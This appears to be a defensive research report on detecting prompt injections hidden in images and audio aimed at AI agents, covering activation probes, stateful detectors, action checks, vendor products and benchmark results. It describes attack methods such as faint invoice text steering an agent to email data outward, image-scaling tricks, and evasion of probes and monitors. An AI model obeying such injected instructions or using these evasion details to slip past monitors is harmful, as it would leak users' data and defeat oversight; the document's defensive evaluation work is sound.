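A language model processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, known as activations, for every token of text or image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 activations per token at each. A linear probe is a small classifier that converts such a list into a probability:

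p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ (sigma) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, p. Suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, and b is −1. The total is then 1.4 and p is 0.80, so a probe with an alert threshold of 0.5 flags the input.

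To train the probe, researchers run labelled attacks and harmless inputs through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless inputs. The model doesn't change. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

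### Probes in production at Anthropic and Google

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained a probe to detect jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It scores the conversation token by token while the model writes its answer. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a conversation that ends harmfully may begin harmlessly. They therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alert.

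When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic tested this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. Testers also made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious vulnerability. These results concern text jailbreaks about weapons, so they are weak evidence about detecting instructions injected through an image.

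*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text dilutes the signal. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average.

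The researchers' preferred probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But it missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Images and video produce many tokens too, so a probe that averages over all of them could presumably miss a short instruction in one corner of a screenshot.

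### Probing a model while it reads an image

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, use the model's own tendency to refuse as the signal. They first collect words that the model uses in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". At each layer, HiddenDetect takes the activations at the last position of the input and converts them into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at that point. It then measures how well those scores match the refusal words:

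Fₗ = cos(vₗ, r)

The list vₗ contains the vocabulary scores at layer l, and r contains a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word. HiddenDetect roughly adds up F over the layers that best separate a few safe and unsafe examples, and flags the input if the total is high enough.

Jiang and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. On the model LLaVA, HiddenDetect reached 0.997 on one set of image jailbreaks and 0.846 on another, compared with 0.850 and 0.713 for CIDER. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal is weaker and appears in later layers when a jailbreak uses an image.

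AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) retested HiddenDetect with a threshold that allowed at most 0.1% false alarms on a separate set of examples. At that threshold, HiddenDetect missed every visual jailbreak in the test and 91% of the visual injections. The missed injections are easy to explain, because HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal and a model has no particular reason to refuse to send an email.

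Azov and colleagues' own detector, SALLIE, learns from injections as well as jailbreaks. It stores the model's activations for about 65,000 labelled examples. For a new input, it finds the k most similar examples at each layer, calculates the share that are malicious, and averages that share over a range of layers. For instance, if 9 of the 11 most similar examples at one layer are malicious, that layer's score is 0.82.

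SALLIE's results depended heavily on the model that supplied the activations. With Phi-3.5, it detected all 646 visual attacks but flagged 11% of harmless images, although the researchers had set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A different configuration on the same model produced no false alarms and missed very few attacks. With Gemma 3, SALLIE flagged no harmless images but missed 29% of the attacks. It caught nearly all the web-page injections from VPI-Bench but none of the 140 injections from another benchmark. An average detection rate could therefore hide a type of attack that always gets through. A company would also have to calibrate such a detector on its own model and images.

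### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the attack. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it processed screenshots from recorded web tasks, some with a malicious banner added. The probe separated the screenshots with the banner from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour.

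| Content of the other banner | AUROC of malicious banner against it |
|---|---|
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.990 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.489 |

The probe could not distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. It had apparently learned to recognise banners containing text, or their typical look, and would flag many ordinary advertisements. The test used only 20 recorded tasks, so the figure for scrambled letters could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.65, but even 0.65 would be poor for a detector that had seemed almost perfect.

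Text agents have the same problem. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) presents a probe that recognises when an agent has just read an injection. When the probe raises an alert, the system adds a line of reasoning to the start of the model's response but doesn't block anything. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) give the reported AUROC of these probes as 0.93 to 0.98. They then showed that a classifier with no access to the model, using only the lengths of the texts and the position in the conversation, could score 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

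Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect injections in six open models, then tested the probes at the same point in the same task with the injection removed. The standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding both kinds of case to the training data as harmless examples reduced these rates to 17% and 11%.

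With a stricter threshold, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, and 82% in applications not used in their training. The experiment used one benchmark of simulated applications and no attacks designed to evade the probes. *Get my drift?* (2024) avoids part of the problem differently, by comparing the model's activations before and after it reads outside content. The conversation up to that point is the same in both cases, so position in the conversation can't explain the difference.

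### Who can read the activations

A company that uses a hosted model through an API normally receives the model's answers but not its activations, and the same is true of any third-party AIDR product the company buys. Only the provider, or a company that runs an open model on its own servers, can use a probe on the deployed model itself. Providers have begun to use probes to detect injections. Kale and Vishwanath, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

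Azov and colleagues suggest that a company could get around this restriction by passing each input through its own small open model and reading that model's activations, but they didn't test this. It might work for written instructions, which both models can read. But a perturbation computed for the hosted model might not affect the small one, in which case the probe wouldn't detect the attack.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

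An attacker without access to a model's weights often has to find a perturbation by trial and error, as in HiddenLayer's one-pixel attack. This produces a series of nearly identical queries, and *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed finding them with a "stateful" detector, which stores earlier queries.

The detector converts each image into a short list of numbers, e(x), with a neural network trained to give similar images similar lists. It then finds the k earlier queries that are closest to the new one and averages their distances:

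d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖e(x) − e(xᵢ)‖, summed over the k nearest earlier queries

A small d means the new image closely resembles several earlier ones, so the detector raises an alert when d falls below a threshold. It can then reject the query or suspend the account. In an invented example with k = 50, the average distance to the nearest neighbours might be 0.6 for unrelated holiday photographs and 0.02 for successive versions of an attack image.

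*Blacklight* (2020) criticises the original design for clearing its memory after each detection, which meant that it caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. A patient attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight's own defence did better, reducing the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

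Those attackers didn't adapt to the defence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that an attacker can adjust the size and direction of each change to keep the queries just far enough apart to avoid detection. Harmless queries can also resemble each other. Hundreds of invoices on the same supplier's template would presumably set off a detector with a generous similarity threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore adds a second signal, which is how the model's predicted probabilities change from one query to the next. Each query in an attack builds on the last answer, so the probabilities should depend on the earlier ones.

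HiddenLayer sells a product based on this general idea. The product observes only vectorised inputs, the numbers that go into a model, so it doesn't need access to the model's activations. According to the datasheet, it stops attempts to explore or copy a model through repeated queries. The datasheet mentions supervised and unsupervised learning and behavioural analysis, but it doesn't specify a distance measure or give detection rates.

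A single prepared image, like the hidden instruction in a CV, leaves no series of queries to detect. It has no close neighbours, so d is as large as for any ordinary upload. Some detectors can't check a lone query at all. The one in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) starts checking only after it has stored k queries, and its evaluation assumes that they all come from one user. A product that analyses each call separately, as CrowdStrike's interface does, also can't compare queries at the time of the call.

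Repeated attempts still work for some attackers. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Two hundred attempts on one company's agent would leave evidence, but an attacker who rewords the instruction each time could keep the distances large. In that case, the number of blocked or failed attempts from the same sender might be a better signal.

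### Checking an agent's actions against the user's request

Any product that sits between an agent and its tools can observe the tool calls, no matter who runs the model. It can then check whether the user's request explains each call, for example by having a second model judge whether the request and the proposed call fit together. This second model shouldn't read the web page or invoice that the agent has read, because an instruction hidden there could influence its verdict too. Without that content, however, some legitimate calls look suspicious. If the user writes "reply to the address on the invoice", the second model can't tell whether the agent has the right address.

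Anthropic's Auto Mode includes a check of this general type. The Decoder describes two layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests of browser-based injections, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these layers and 0% with both. The published comparison doesn't separate their effects, so it's unclear how much the action check contributed. Checking whether an action is dangerous also differs from checking whether it is unrelated to the request, since deleting a folder is dangerous even if the user asked for it.

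Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request fails to detect an attack if the attacker gets the user to make the request. *PromptFix* (Rebholz) retells an internal exercise at Anthropic in which the red team emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, which did as instructed, and the red team obtained the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service. A rule that no agent may send credentials outside the company could have stopped this, as could an alert that the employee's agent was accessing credentials it had never accessed before.

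Such an alert requires a behavioural baseline, a record of what an agent or user normally does. CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian's Agent Graph already connects what someone asked an agent to do with the events that followed. The company lists baselines for users and agents as "coming soon" and gives no detection figures for either feature.

### The invoice example, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the accounts agent from the earlier example to summarise the invoice whose faint text tells the agent to email last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent is allowed to search the invoice folder and send email because it also answers suppliers' questions.

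When the picture arrives, a detector that compares queries finds nothing similar and raises no alert. If the company hosts the model, or the provider runs a probe, the first chance of an alert comes when the model reads the picture, before it writes anything. The probe has to recognise an injection written in an image. HiddenDetect mostly failed to do this, while SALLIE did it well on some models and benchmarks.

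The agent's first tool call is a search for last month's invoices. Its permissions allow this, but the request was to summarize one invoice, which doesn't require any others, so comparing the call with the request should raise an alert. The alert may be weak, because a helpful agent might look up earlier invoices to check whether the price had changed.

The second call, to the email tool, is much harder to explain, because the user asked for a summary and mentioned no recipient. A permission that covers email in general would allow the call, while one that covers only known suppliers' addresses would block it. The baseline also produces an alert if, say, the agent sent an email in only 5 of its last 10,000 summary tasks. In a company with 2,000 summaries a day, the same rule would interrupt about one legitimate email a day, which seems tolerable if someone only has to click "approve".

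| Moment | Evidence that could raise an alert | Harm if the product stops the agent here |
|---|---|---|
| The picture arrives | None from earlier queries | None |
| The model reads the picture | Activation probe | None |
| The agent asks to search for other invoices | Mismatch with the request | None, because the search hasn't run |
| The agent asks to send the email | Mismatch with the request, unknown recipient, departure from the baseline | The model has read invoices it didn't need, but they haven't gone to the attacker |
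| The company reads the log afterwards | The same mismatches, and the mail server's record | The attacker has the invoices |

The last two rows may use identical detectors and differ only in whether the product holds the call while checking it or checks a log afterwards. Holding every call adds delay, so a company might hold only calls that send, pay, delete or run something. That would stop the email but let the search through, which is acceptable as long as the list of held calls covers every way data can leave the company. For example, an agent that can open web pages could send data to an attacker as part of a web address.

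If the hidden text had instead been an instruction to give a different bank account number in the summary, the agent would have made no tool call. The summary would have matched the request, the permissions and the baseline, and the harm would have come later, when the employee paid the wrong account. The doctored scans work the same way. Checks on actions can't catch this kind of attack, so the defender has to rely on a probe, a check of the image, or a person who compares the answer with the original.

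## Which commercial products check images and audio?

Several commercial products accept images, but some check them only for violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content, and would probably miss the faint instruction in the accounts agent's invoice. Few vendors document a check for instructions hidden in images, and audio gets even less attention. Technical documentation is better evidence of coverage than advertising, because customers write code that depends on it, but it doesn't show how well a check works.

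### What "multimodal" can mean

A vendor can truthfully call a product multimodal even if it would miss the invoice. The word may mean only that the product protects applications whose models accept images but checks just the typed text, or that a request can include an image without causing an error. A product that does examine the image may extract the words, classify what the picture shows, or judge the picture and typed text together. Any of these products may check for harmful content rather than instructions.

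NVIDIA's guardrail documentation, for example, uses the term "multimodal data" for a check in which a vision model judges whether an image is safe. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes adding image checks to an existing content-moderation service. Oracle lists screenshots and pictures with embedded text among the suitable inputs, so the service apparently considers words in a picture, but its stated purpose is to find unsafe content.

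Microsoft's content-safety service includes an interface that analyses an image together with text. The text in Microsoft's example is a death threat, which suggests that the interface is meant to detect harmful content. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for prompt injection, is a separate service, so the image interface isn't evidence that Prompt Shields checks images.

### What CrowdStrike documents about images

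On 21 October 2026, CrowdStrike's *AIDR API Reference* described a message's content as "the multimodel [sic] text or image input that will be analyzed". Taken alone, this says that AIDR analyses images, but the reference gave no image formats or size limit, and no example of a request containing an image.

The word "image" also appears in two other fields, where it refers to a "process image", the program file from which an operating system starts a process. AIDR uses these fields to record the file's name and hash when it inspects network traffic on a device. They are not evidence that AIDR supports pictures.

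CrowdStrike's API guide, from the same date, defines a message's content as a text string, and all its examples are text. It also says that AIDR works with OpenAI's chat format, which allows images in messages. AIDR may therefore accept a request containing a picture, but this wouldn't show that any detector had examined the picture. The malicious-prompt detector converts fields to text, which could include OCR, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention OCR in either document.

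The detector descriptions don't resolve the difference. CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules* covers twelve detectors, the eleven from the product overview and one for malicious skills and tools, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. None of the descriptions mentions images or audio. The emoji detector comes closest to NVIDIA's picture puzzles, since it can flag a prompt in which a key emoji replaces the word "key". But an emoji is a text character with its own code, unlike a key drawn in a picture, which is made of pixels. *Prompt Rules* also describes what AIDR returns for each detection, such as a score, a matched value or a position in the JSON, and none of these results describes an area of a picture.

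CrowdStrike's public release notes are about text too. On 6 March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that its malicious-prompt detector now raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore", and was better at detecting prompts with emojis, invisible characters, or instructions split up with slashes or dashes. On 30 March, Lapine (2026) reported that the detector now used an ensemble, a group of models that work together, but didn't mention images.

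CrowdStrike had moved later notes to its documentation portal by 24 October, according to its *AIDR Change Log*. The company requires a customer login for its platform release notes, so the public may not learn of later changes. Prospective customers should ask CrowdStrike for the notes.

CrowdStrike says in one place that AIDR analyses image input, but its guide, detector descriptions and public release notes describe only text. The reply format in the reference is named "Pangea standard response schema", and Pangea described its AI Guard interfaces as accepting text. This is only weak evidence that AIDR still accepts just text, because CrowdStrike has changed the detectors since it bought Pangea. AIDR may read images, but buyers should test this before relying on it.

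A simple test would largely settle whether AIDR can read words in images. CrowdStrike's examples use the invalid social security number 900-12-3456, which the personal-data detector flags in text. A buyer could type the number to confirm that the detector is on, then send a clear picture of it directly to the API. Reporting the number would show that AIDR can read words in images, but if AIDR misses it, the buyer has no reason to expect it to find a written instruction in a picture.

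### HiddenLayer and Zenity

HiddenLayer's monitoring of repeated queries can cover images, because it works on the numbers an application converts a picture into. It wouldn't catch a single invoice prepared by an attacker. Buyers should ask whether HiddenLayer's later product for generative AI examines the pictures in the traffic it intercepts or only the text around them.

A product that monitors an agent's actions, as Zenity's does, could stop the email that sends out the old invoices without examining the picture. But it would have little chance of catching a wrong bank account number in a summary.

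### Products that document more for images

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring applications, has a service called AI Guard, a different product from Pangea's AI Guard. Datadog's *AI Guard* (November 2026) says that the service evaluates only text and images, not audio. A fast classifier checks text first and passes suspicious conversations to a large language model. Images always go straight to the language model, so checking them takes longer.

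AI Guard's attack categories include indirect prompt injection, which Datadog defines as instructions in third-party content that are meant to steer an agent. Images go through the same service, which is reasonable evidence that Datadog intends to check them for injections. But the documentation doesn't include an example of an instruction found in an image. Its sample request is just a question about what an image shows.

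The sample code in Datadog's *SDK* puts the question and the picture in the same message. According to Datadog's *HTTP API*, AI Guard evaluates the last message and uses earlier ones as context. AI Guard may therefore catch a harmful request split between text and an image, or between two messages, if the application submits the whole conversation. CrowdStrike's AIDR skips earlier messages.

AI Guard doesn't parse PDF or Word files, so Datadog tells developers to extract the text or send the document as an image. Extracted text leaves out words that are part of a picture, and an image of the page may not show text that the author made invisible. If the model receives the original PDF, it may read something that neither copy contains.

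By default, AI Guard only reports attacks. When a customer turns on blocking, Datadog's ready-made integrations stop the call, while its SDK raises an error that the customer's code has to handle. With the HTTP API, the customer's code has to do the blocking. Each customer organisation can make 700 requests a minute, and above that limit the ready-made integrations let calls through unchecked. An agent that made 42 checks for a task with 20 tool calls, as in the earlier calculation, would reach this limit at about 16 tasks a minute.

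The log may not preserve the picture either. By default, Datadog records at most 524,288 bytes of each message's content and cuts off the rest. If that content includes a picture in base64, the log can hold no more than 384 KiB of the original file. An investigator would need a separate copy of any larger file.

Enkrypt AI makes the most explicit claim about injections. Its *Detect Image* interface accepts a picture with a text prompt and offers separate detectors for toxicity, sexual content, injection attacks, personal data and policy violations. Customers can switch on the injection detector and get a separate result from it, which makes the claim easy to test, although the detector could still miss faint text.

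### The picture has to reach the detector

A gateway can leave images out of what it sends to a security product for checking. Bifrost, for example, extracts the text and tool information from a request before calling CrowdStrike's AIDR, so an image sent through this integration would presumably reach the model unchecked, even if AIDR can read images. TrueFoundry, another gateway, sends AIDR the results of an agent's tools as text. NVIDIA's toolkit can also call AIDR, but NVIDIA says this integration fails open, meaning that it lets content through if the call fails.

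Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says that Model Armor inspects both the visual content of an image and the text in it for "embedded threats", sensitive information and policy violations. "Embedded threats" could well include injected instructions, but a buyer should ask Google to confirm that. The service also extracts and scans the text of documents such as PDFs.

Bifrost can send images to Model Armor, but not PDFs. LiteLLM, a competing gateway, has sent PDFs, Word files and several other document types to Model Armor since version 1.92.0, but it lets images through unscanned. A customer of either gateway could therefore use Model Armor and still have some types of file go unchecked.

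Bifrost also says Model Armor can't screen an item that mixes text and an image, so Bifrost submits each picture separately. If a harmful request were split between text and a picture, each part would get its own verdict. Bifrost describes image screening as a preview feature that customers have to turn on, and it is available only in Google's US and EU multi-regions.

The same problem can arise inside an agent. Datadog describes a managed agent on Amazon's Bedrock service in which the developer's code runs only when the agent uses a tool. A guardrail in that code doesn't receive the full conversation, so it might check a request to send an email without the picture that prompted it.

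### What the documentation says about images

A month in brackets is the date of the documentation, where known. "Not documented" means the vendor's technical pages on the product don't cover the question, so the product may still have the feature.

| Product | What it looks for in images | How it examines them | Format and size limits | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR (October 2026) | Not documented, although the reference mentions image input | Not documented; most detectors convert fields to text | 1 MiB per request; formats not documented | Yes, with some collectors |
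| Datadog AI Guard (November 2026) | Attacks in general, including indirect injection | Language model, with the conversation as context | Not documented; examples use JPEG | Yes, once the customer turns it on |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | "Embedded threats", sensitive data and policy violations | Visual content and text in the image | JPEG, PNG or BMP up to 4 MiB, according to Bifrost | Yes, if the integration enforces the verdict |
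| Enkrypt AI image detection | Injections, harmful content and personal data | Image together with a text prompt | Base64-encoded image | The customer's code has to act on the result |
| Microsoft image-and-text analysis (June 2026) | Apparently harmful content | Image together with optional text | Up to 7,200 by 7,200 pixels; 4 MB in the 2025 documentation | The customer's code has to act on the result |
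| Oracle image moderation | Unsafe content | Image alone or with text | JPEG, PNG or WebP | The customer's code has to act on the result |

To fit a 4 MiB limit, the uncompressed 4,000 by 4,000 pixel picture from the image-scaling example would have to shrink by a factor of about 11, compared with about 61 for CrowdStrike's AIDR. A developer is therefore less likely to have to submit a heavily altered copy.

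### Audio

Datadog says that AI Guard evaluates only text and images, so it does not check audio. CrowdStrike's reference mentions text and images but not audio, and none of its detector descriptions mentions audio either. The Microsoft and Enkrypt AI interfaces in the table accept an image and text.

A company with a voice agent would therefore have to transcribe each recording and submit the transcript to one of these products, which could catch a harmful spoken request. To have a chance of catching recordings altered with an artificial echo, the company should also submit the model's output, where the hidden instruction may appear.

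### Questions for vendors, and how to test the answers

A buyer should test the complete application rather than rely on the vendor's demonstration. AIDR has a sandbox where an administrator can test a policy by typing a message, but this doesn't show how AIDR handles an uploaded picture. The test should use invented data and an email tool that can't send anything outside the company.

Each test picture needs a harmless counterpart with the same layout and about the same amount of text. Otherwise a detector that flags every picture containing a banner would appear to work well, like the probe that couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from scrambled letters. The tester should begin with a typed attack that the product is known to catch. In three of the four languages that Datadog's SDK supports, the check returns "ALLOW" for every request until the customer turns on a setting, so a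 test with no detections may mean only that the setting is off.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the product read words in pictures? | Type an invented social security number that it flags, then submit a clear picture of the same number. |
| Does it look for instructions or only for harmful content? | Submit one picture that tells the agent to forward a file and another that contains a violent threat. |
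| Can it read faint text? | Lower the contrast step by step, and record when the detector stops reacting and when the model stops following the instruction. |
| Does it consider text and images together? | Split a harmful request between the prompt and a picture, after checking that neither half triggers an alert alone. |
| Does it check the copy that the model receives? | Use Anamorpher to make a picture whose instruction appears only after the application shrinks it. |
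| Can it detect a command made of pictures? | Find a picture puzzle that the company's own model solves, and submit it with an ordinary request. |
| Does it check pictures that an agent finds for itself? | Put the instruction in a test web page or email, and ask the agent to open it. |
| Does the file type matter? | Submit the same page as a PNG, a PDF with selectable text and a PDF that contains only a scan. |
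| Can it detect an attack in sound? | Submit a spoken instruction, then an altered recording that changes the model's answer but not the transcript. |
| Does a block stop the request? | Check the model's and tools' own logs, not just the product's "blocked" label. |
| What happens if the check fails? | Submit a file just over the size limit, then disconnect the service and submit a normal one. |

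Buyers can't learn from a test what happens to images after the vendor receives them. Datadog, for example, processes all AI Guard evaluations in the US and uses outside model providers, which it says retain no data. A hospital would have to settle in its contract whether patients' scans may be sent to the US and to those providers.

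## How well does detection work, and can a system rely on it?

CrowdStrike advertises that it detects 99% of prompt attacks. In published tests on images, detectors caught from almost none to more than 90% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Even the best ones missed some attacks and flagged some harmless pages. Whether a system can rely on detection therefore depends largely on how much harm one missed attack could do.

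### What CrowdStrike discloses about its 99%

In late November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* product page advertised 99% "detection efficacy" for prompt attacks and a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. In a footnote, CrowdStrike attributes both figures to "internal benchmark testing" but doesn't say which attacks it used, how many harmless prompts the detector flagged, or whether any test included an image.

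"Efficacy" has no fixed meaning here. It could mean the true positive rate, which is 100% even for a detector that flags everything, or accuracy, the share of all test inputs classified correctly. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate in a test with 9,900 harmless prompts and 100 attacks.

Cankurt, in *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR*, a product review updated in July 2026, attributes slightly different figures to the company: "up to 99%" and less than 30 milliseconds. "Up to" suggests that 99% was the best result rather than the typical one. The two sample events in CrowdStrike's documentation took about 80 milliseconds, which fits the newer latency figure better than the older one, but neither was a benchmark.

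Cankurt also says that AIDR inspects images, and includes a picture of CrowdStrike's Python toolkit blocking an "invisible image-based injection". CrowdStrike's technical documentation has nothing this specific about images, but one blocked example is not enough to estimate the detection rate.

Even a true positive rate of 99% would leave an opening for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

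1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent. A detector that misses a particular wording once will probably miss it again, which helps the attacker. But a company can suspend a sender after a few blocked attempts.

### Independent tests on images

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images, mostly screenshots of web pages. The malicious images came from six published attacks on web agents. Some attacks put readable instructions on the page, while others changed pixels imperceptibly. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught. The last two rows combine five detectors.

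| Detector | Pop-ups | Malicious posts | Perturbed pages | All attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked whether the image is malicious | 75% | 93% | 0% | 38% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned as a detector | 58% | 57% | 6% | 21% | 9.3% |
| JailGuard | 8% | 4% | 5% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Alert if any of the five flags the image | 85% | 100% | 13% | 50% | 13.8% |
| Alert if most of the five flag it | 6% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

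GPT-4o's average detection rate of 38% mostly reflects the mix of attacks in the test. It caught about 81% of the visible attacks and less than 1% of the perturbed images, which made up just over half of the test. By changing the share of perturbed images, a vendor could report any rate from less than 1% to about 81% for the same detector.

JailGuard did far worse than in its developers' tests. Liu and colleagues asked the model only to describe each altered copy of an image, and an injection that changes an agent's next click may not change the description. The researchers trained or configured all the detectors without examples of these attacks, so the results are a fair test of how the detectors would handle new attacks.

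The same attack can be much easier to detect in one form than in another. The text detectors caught about 1% of the pop-ups from their text, whereas GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. Liu and colleagues think extra text in the pop-ups obscures the instruction, while the pop-up visibly changes the page. If so, GPT-4o may have been reacting partly to the pop-up itself. The test can't rule this out because it didn't compare the attacked pages with copies containing a harmless pop-up.

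*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used closer matches, pairing each attacked page with a clean copy that is identical except for the injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, from Perplexity and Purdue University, trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on other pages from the same dataset. The test had 9,175 pairs. The table gives the results for screenshots, with detection rates calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

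| Detector | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% |

The four general models are small or inexpensive, and larger ones would probably do better. When the test used each page's HTML instead of a screenshot, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged 14% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4%. However, rankings can change between formats. GPT-5.4 nano did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the HTML pages but much worse on the screenshots.

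BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, so a small specialised detector can do very well on attacks like those it was trained on. But the researchers had three language models judge each page twice, and kept the page only if at least four of the six judgements found an injection. The test therefore leaves out attacks that those models can't recognise. The attacks are also made of words, so the results don't cover perturbations or commands made of pictures.

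A false positive rate of 6% per page is a problem for an agent that browses. If false alarms were independent, an agent that opened 20 clean pages would have about a 70% chance of triggering at least one. False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks a page in pieces. Liu and colleagues calculated that a 2.5% false positive rate per piece of text becomes about 15.5% per page when pages average 6.7 pieces.

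### Whether the detector found the right thing

A detector can correctly flag an image as an attack, but for the wrong reason. *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested six models on 9,954 screenshots, each shown with the user's request and containing an added line of text. In 62% of cases the added line would divert the agent from the request, and in the rest it was harmless. The models had to decide whether there was an attack and mark the text responsible.

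GPT-5.6-luna caught about 72% of the attacks and Qwen3-VL-32B about 48%, based on the paper's figures for detection and location. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 4 Scout were almost equally good at scoring attacks higher than harmless images, but Qwen3-VL-8B both caught an attack and marked the right place in 43% of cases, compared with 5% for Llama 4 Scout.

A wrong location doesn't matter if the product blocks the whole page. If the product redacts only the marked area, it will cover something harmless and pass the attack to the model. An investigator who relies on the location will also look at the wrong part of the page.

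Lee and Choi then replaced each malicious line with one that fit the user's request, keeping its position and style. GPT-5.6-luna stopped flagging 80% of the cases it had originally caught. Gemma 3 27B stopped flagging only 23% of its cases, so it was probably reacting to the look of the text or to something else on the page. The activation probe that couldn't distinguish a malicious banner from scrambled letters had a similar problem. Models generated most of the test material, and people checked only some of the labels, so small differences between detectors may not be meaningful.

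A detector's test results depend on the harmless images as much as on the attacks. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a detector that prompts a general model with a few examples to reason about the input. The paper reports up to 99.28% accuracy on images and 100% precision, which means no false alarms. However, 1,000 of the 1,072 harmless images were photographs of yoga poses, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on the images most companies handle.

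The other 72 images are more relevant, but they are too few to show that the detector raises no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 4% of such images would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 72. Li and Li also report catching 99.8% of 500 perturbed web pages, the kind of attack that GPT-4o missed completely in *WAInjectBench*. They tell the model to look for greenish or purple tints and grain, and explain in the prompt that real websites tend to use flat, clean colours. This may work well on that attack, but it could also flag ordinary pages, many of which contain grainy photographs.

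### What text tests can't show about images

Most detector tests use only text, and a good result there may not carry over to images. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave guard models 100 harmful requests as typed text, then as plain text in an image. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the images, because both models accept only text and never received the words in the picture. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, blocked 99 in each format.

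A company could easily miss this failure because the model behind the guard may refuse the request anyway. When one comparison put the requests in images, the system with a multimodal guard refused all 100 and the system with a text-only guard refused 91. The multimodal guard accounted for 99 of its system's refusals, and the text-only guard for none. On Pixtral 12B, a model that refuses less often, the attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard and about as often with either text-only guard. The multimodal guard reduced this to 2%.

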